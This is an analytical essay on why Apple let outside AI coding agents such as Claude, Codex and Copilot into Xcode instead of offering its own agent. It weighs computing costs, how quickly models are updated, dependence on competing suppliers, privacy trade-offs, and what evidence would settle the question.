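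A programmer who writes an iPhone app in another editor, such as Cursor, still needs a Mac and Apple's SDKs, and still publishes through the App Store, so Apple loses little money. But it loses influence, because other companies then decide which toolkit an agent suggests, whether it looks up the latest documentation, and whether the new app uses Apple's newest features.

Apple may have offered its tools to outside agents in the same release because it mainly wanted agents to write good code for its platforms, wherever developers ran them. If it had only wanted to bring developers back to Xcode, it would have had a good reason to keep the tools exclusive.

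### Computing costs and the pace of updates

Apple would have taken on a large and unpredictable expense if it had supplied an agent itself, because someone has to pay for every hour an agent spends reading, writing and rebuilding. In Xcode, developers pay for that time. They log in with their own accounts or API tokens, as Moren noted in *Apple announces Xcode 26.3 with agentic AI integration* on the day of the announcement.

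In Google's Android tests, long tasks cost $3.30 to $52 each. At those rates, a developer who gave an agent one such task on each of 220 working days would use $726 to $11,440 worth of computing a year, and 100,000 developers would use $73 million to $1.1 billion. The upper figure is about what Apple reportedly planned to pay Google each year for the technology behind Siri and the rest of Apple Intelligence.

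These figures are only an illustration, because they include the providers' profit, most programming tasks are smaller than Google's, and Apple could have set limits. In *Claude at Apple*, someone claims that a friend at Apple can spend $200 a day on Claude, which would come to $44,000 for one engineer over the same 220 days. The claim is secondhand and unconfirmed, and it describes a spending limit rather than actual spending, but it is one more reason to doubt that Apple would offer unlimited agents for free.

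Apple does pay for some AI use by outside developers. Since June 2026, developers in its small business program who have fewer than 2 million first-time downloads have been able to use Apple's server models in their apps without paying for the cloud computing. But an agent may make hundreds of requests in an hour, while an app that summarizes a note makes one short request.

Outside providers also update their models faster than Apple does. Apple has introduced a new generation of its own models each summer since 2024. ChatGPT in Xcode began with GPT-4.1 in June 2025, and by November 2026 Codex could use GPT-6.1 Sol. If Apple had licensed one of these models and built an agent around it, Apple would have had to test, tune and install every replacement, or leave developers with an old model.

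In a talk about Xcode 26.3, Apple promised that agents would update automatically, but this didn't work smoothly at first. One week after the announcement, Jabrayilov (2026), in *Agentic coding in Xcode*, found the copies of Codex and Claude Code that came with Xcode "a bit outdated" and explained how to make Xcode use a newer copy already on the Mac. Codex then didn't get a newer model until the second release candidate. Apple had passed the development work to the providers, but its own release process could still delay updates.

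Cost better explains why developers need their own accounts than why Apple has no agent of its own, because Apple could have built one and charged for it, as Cursor's maker does.

### What the choice costs

Apple now relies on companies that also compete with it. Google makes Android, the main alternative to iOS. Anthropic and OpenAI have Mac apps where developers can do much of the work they used to do in Xcode, and both companies can add features to those apps before Xcode gets them. They also decide what to charge for their agents and when to retire old models. If a provider's sign-in service fails, the agent in Xcode stops working, and the developer may well blame Apple.

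Offering several agents protects Apple against the loss of any single supplier. In the Siri negotiations, Gurman thought Anthropic had Apple "over a barrel", but in Xcode a developer who finds Claude too expensive can choose another agent. Apple's position is weaker if all the leading providers raise their prices together, or if developers strongly prefer one. Apple also reportedly uses Claude for internal work, and offering other agents in Xcode does not reduce that dependence.

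For developers, the most obvious drawback is the added expense. Xcode is free, but Jabrayilov told readers that they needed an active subscription to use the agents. Someone who wants to compare Claude Agent with Codex on serious work may need two subscriptions. The addition of Copilot should help people whose employers already pay for it, since GitHub supports all its plans in Xcode.

Developers may not notice how much they are using, because Xcode 27 doesn't show usage while an agent works. Answering a highly rated question about this in the June session, Apple's engineers explained that each agent has its own command for checking usage. The command often reports both how full the model's context is and how much the developer has used or spent. A beginner who confuses the two might see plenty of room left in the context and not realize the session has already cost $20. If Apple ran the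 service itself, it could show one price in the same place for everyone.

Privacy is the most serious drawback, because Apple had an alternative. 9to5Mac's *Apple might ditch internal AI efforts for Siri revamp* reported that Apple had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to train versions of their models for Private Cloud Compute. Siri could then have used an outside model without sending people's requests to the company that made it. According to Gurman, Apple's own engineers have a similar arrangement for Claude. Developers outside Apple, however, send their code directly to the provider, on the provider's terms.

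Apple may have had good reasons not to extend that arrangement to Xcode. It would have had to pay for the servers, and Anthropic and OpenAI may not have wanted to hand over their best models for a product used by their own customers. But the arrangement shows that using an outside model doesn't require giving up control over the code.

For privacy, Apple recommends a local model, which needs a powerful Mac to come close to the hosted ones. For developers who would be offline for a while, the engineers suggested planning with a large model first, letting a local one do the work, and having the large model check its assumptions afterward. This doesn't help developers who must never send their project to another company, because the large model needs information about the code to plan the changes.

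### Evidence that would separate the explanations

For 2025, the lack of a good enough model is the best-supported explanation. Swift Assist never appeared, Apple's engineers reportedly complained about the company's own system, and many of them seem to have used Claude instead. Developers' interest in other tools probably affected the timing, but only the dates and some informed guesses support that. Several kinds of evidence would make the picture clearer:

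| Possible observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Apple's best server model handles coding tasks about as well as Claude, but Apple still doesn't offer an agent based on it | A missing model no longer explains the choice |
| Apple releases its own agent and reserves new Xcode tools for it | Letting models compete was a temporary solution |
| Apple releases its own agent and keeps giving the others the same tools | Apple really does see the tools as its advantage |
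| Apple's records show a sharp fall in Xcode use during 2025 and a decision to move the release forward | Developers' departures explain the timing |
| Apple includes a generous amount of agent use in its developer membership | Computing cost was not a major obstacle |

The server that Novichkov tried in the Xcode 27 beta gives outside agents the same tools without opening Xcode's window. Apple would be unlikely to build this if it were determined to bring programmers back to its editor, so the server favors the explanation based on tools. The evidence would be stronger if Apple kept giving outside agents these tools once it had a competing agent of its own.

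An outside developer might be able to test Apple's model, because apps can already use Apple's server models and Xcode accepts any agent that supports ACP. If Apple's terms allow it, the developer could write a small agent around the best available Apple model, give it Xcode's tools and try it on the same tasks as Claude Agent and Codex. The comparison would have to account for the quality of the agent's code as well as the model, for example by also running Claude in the small agent. A result close to Claude's would mean that Apple could offer a competitive agent now, though it wouldn't show that Apple could have done so in February.
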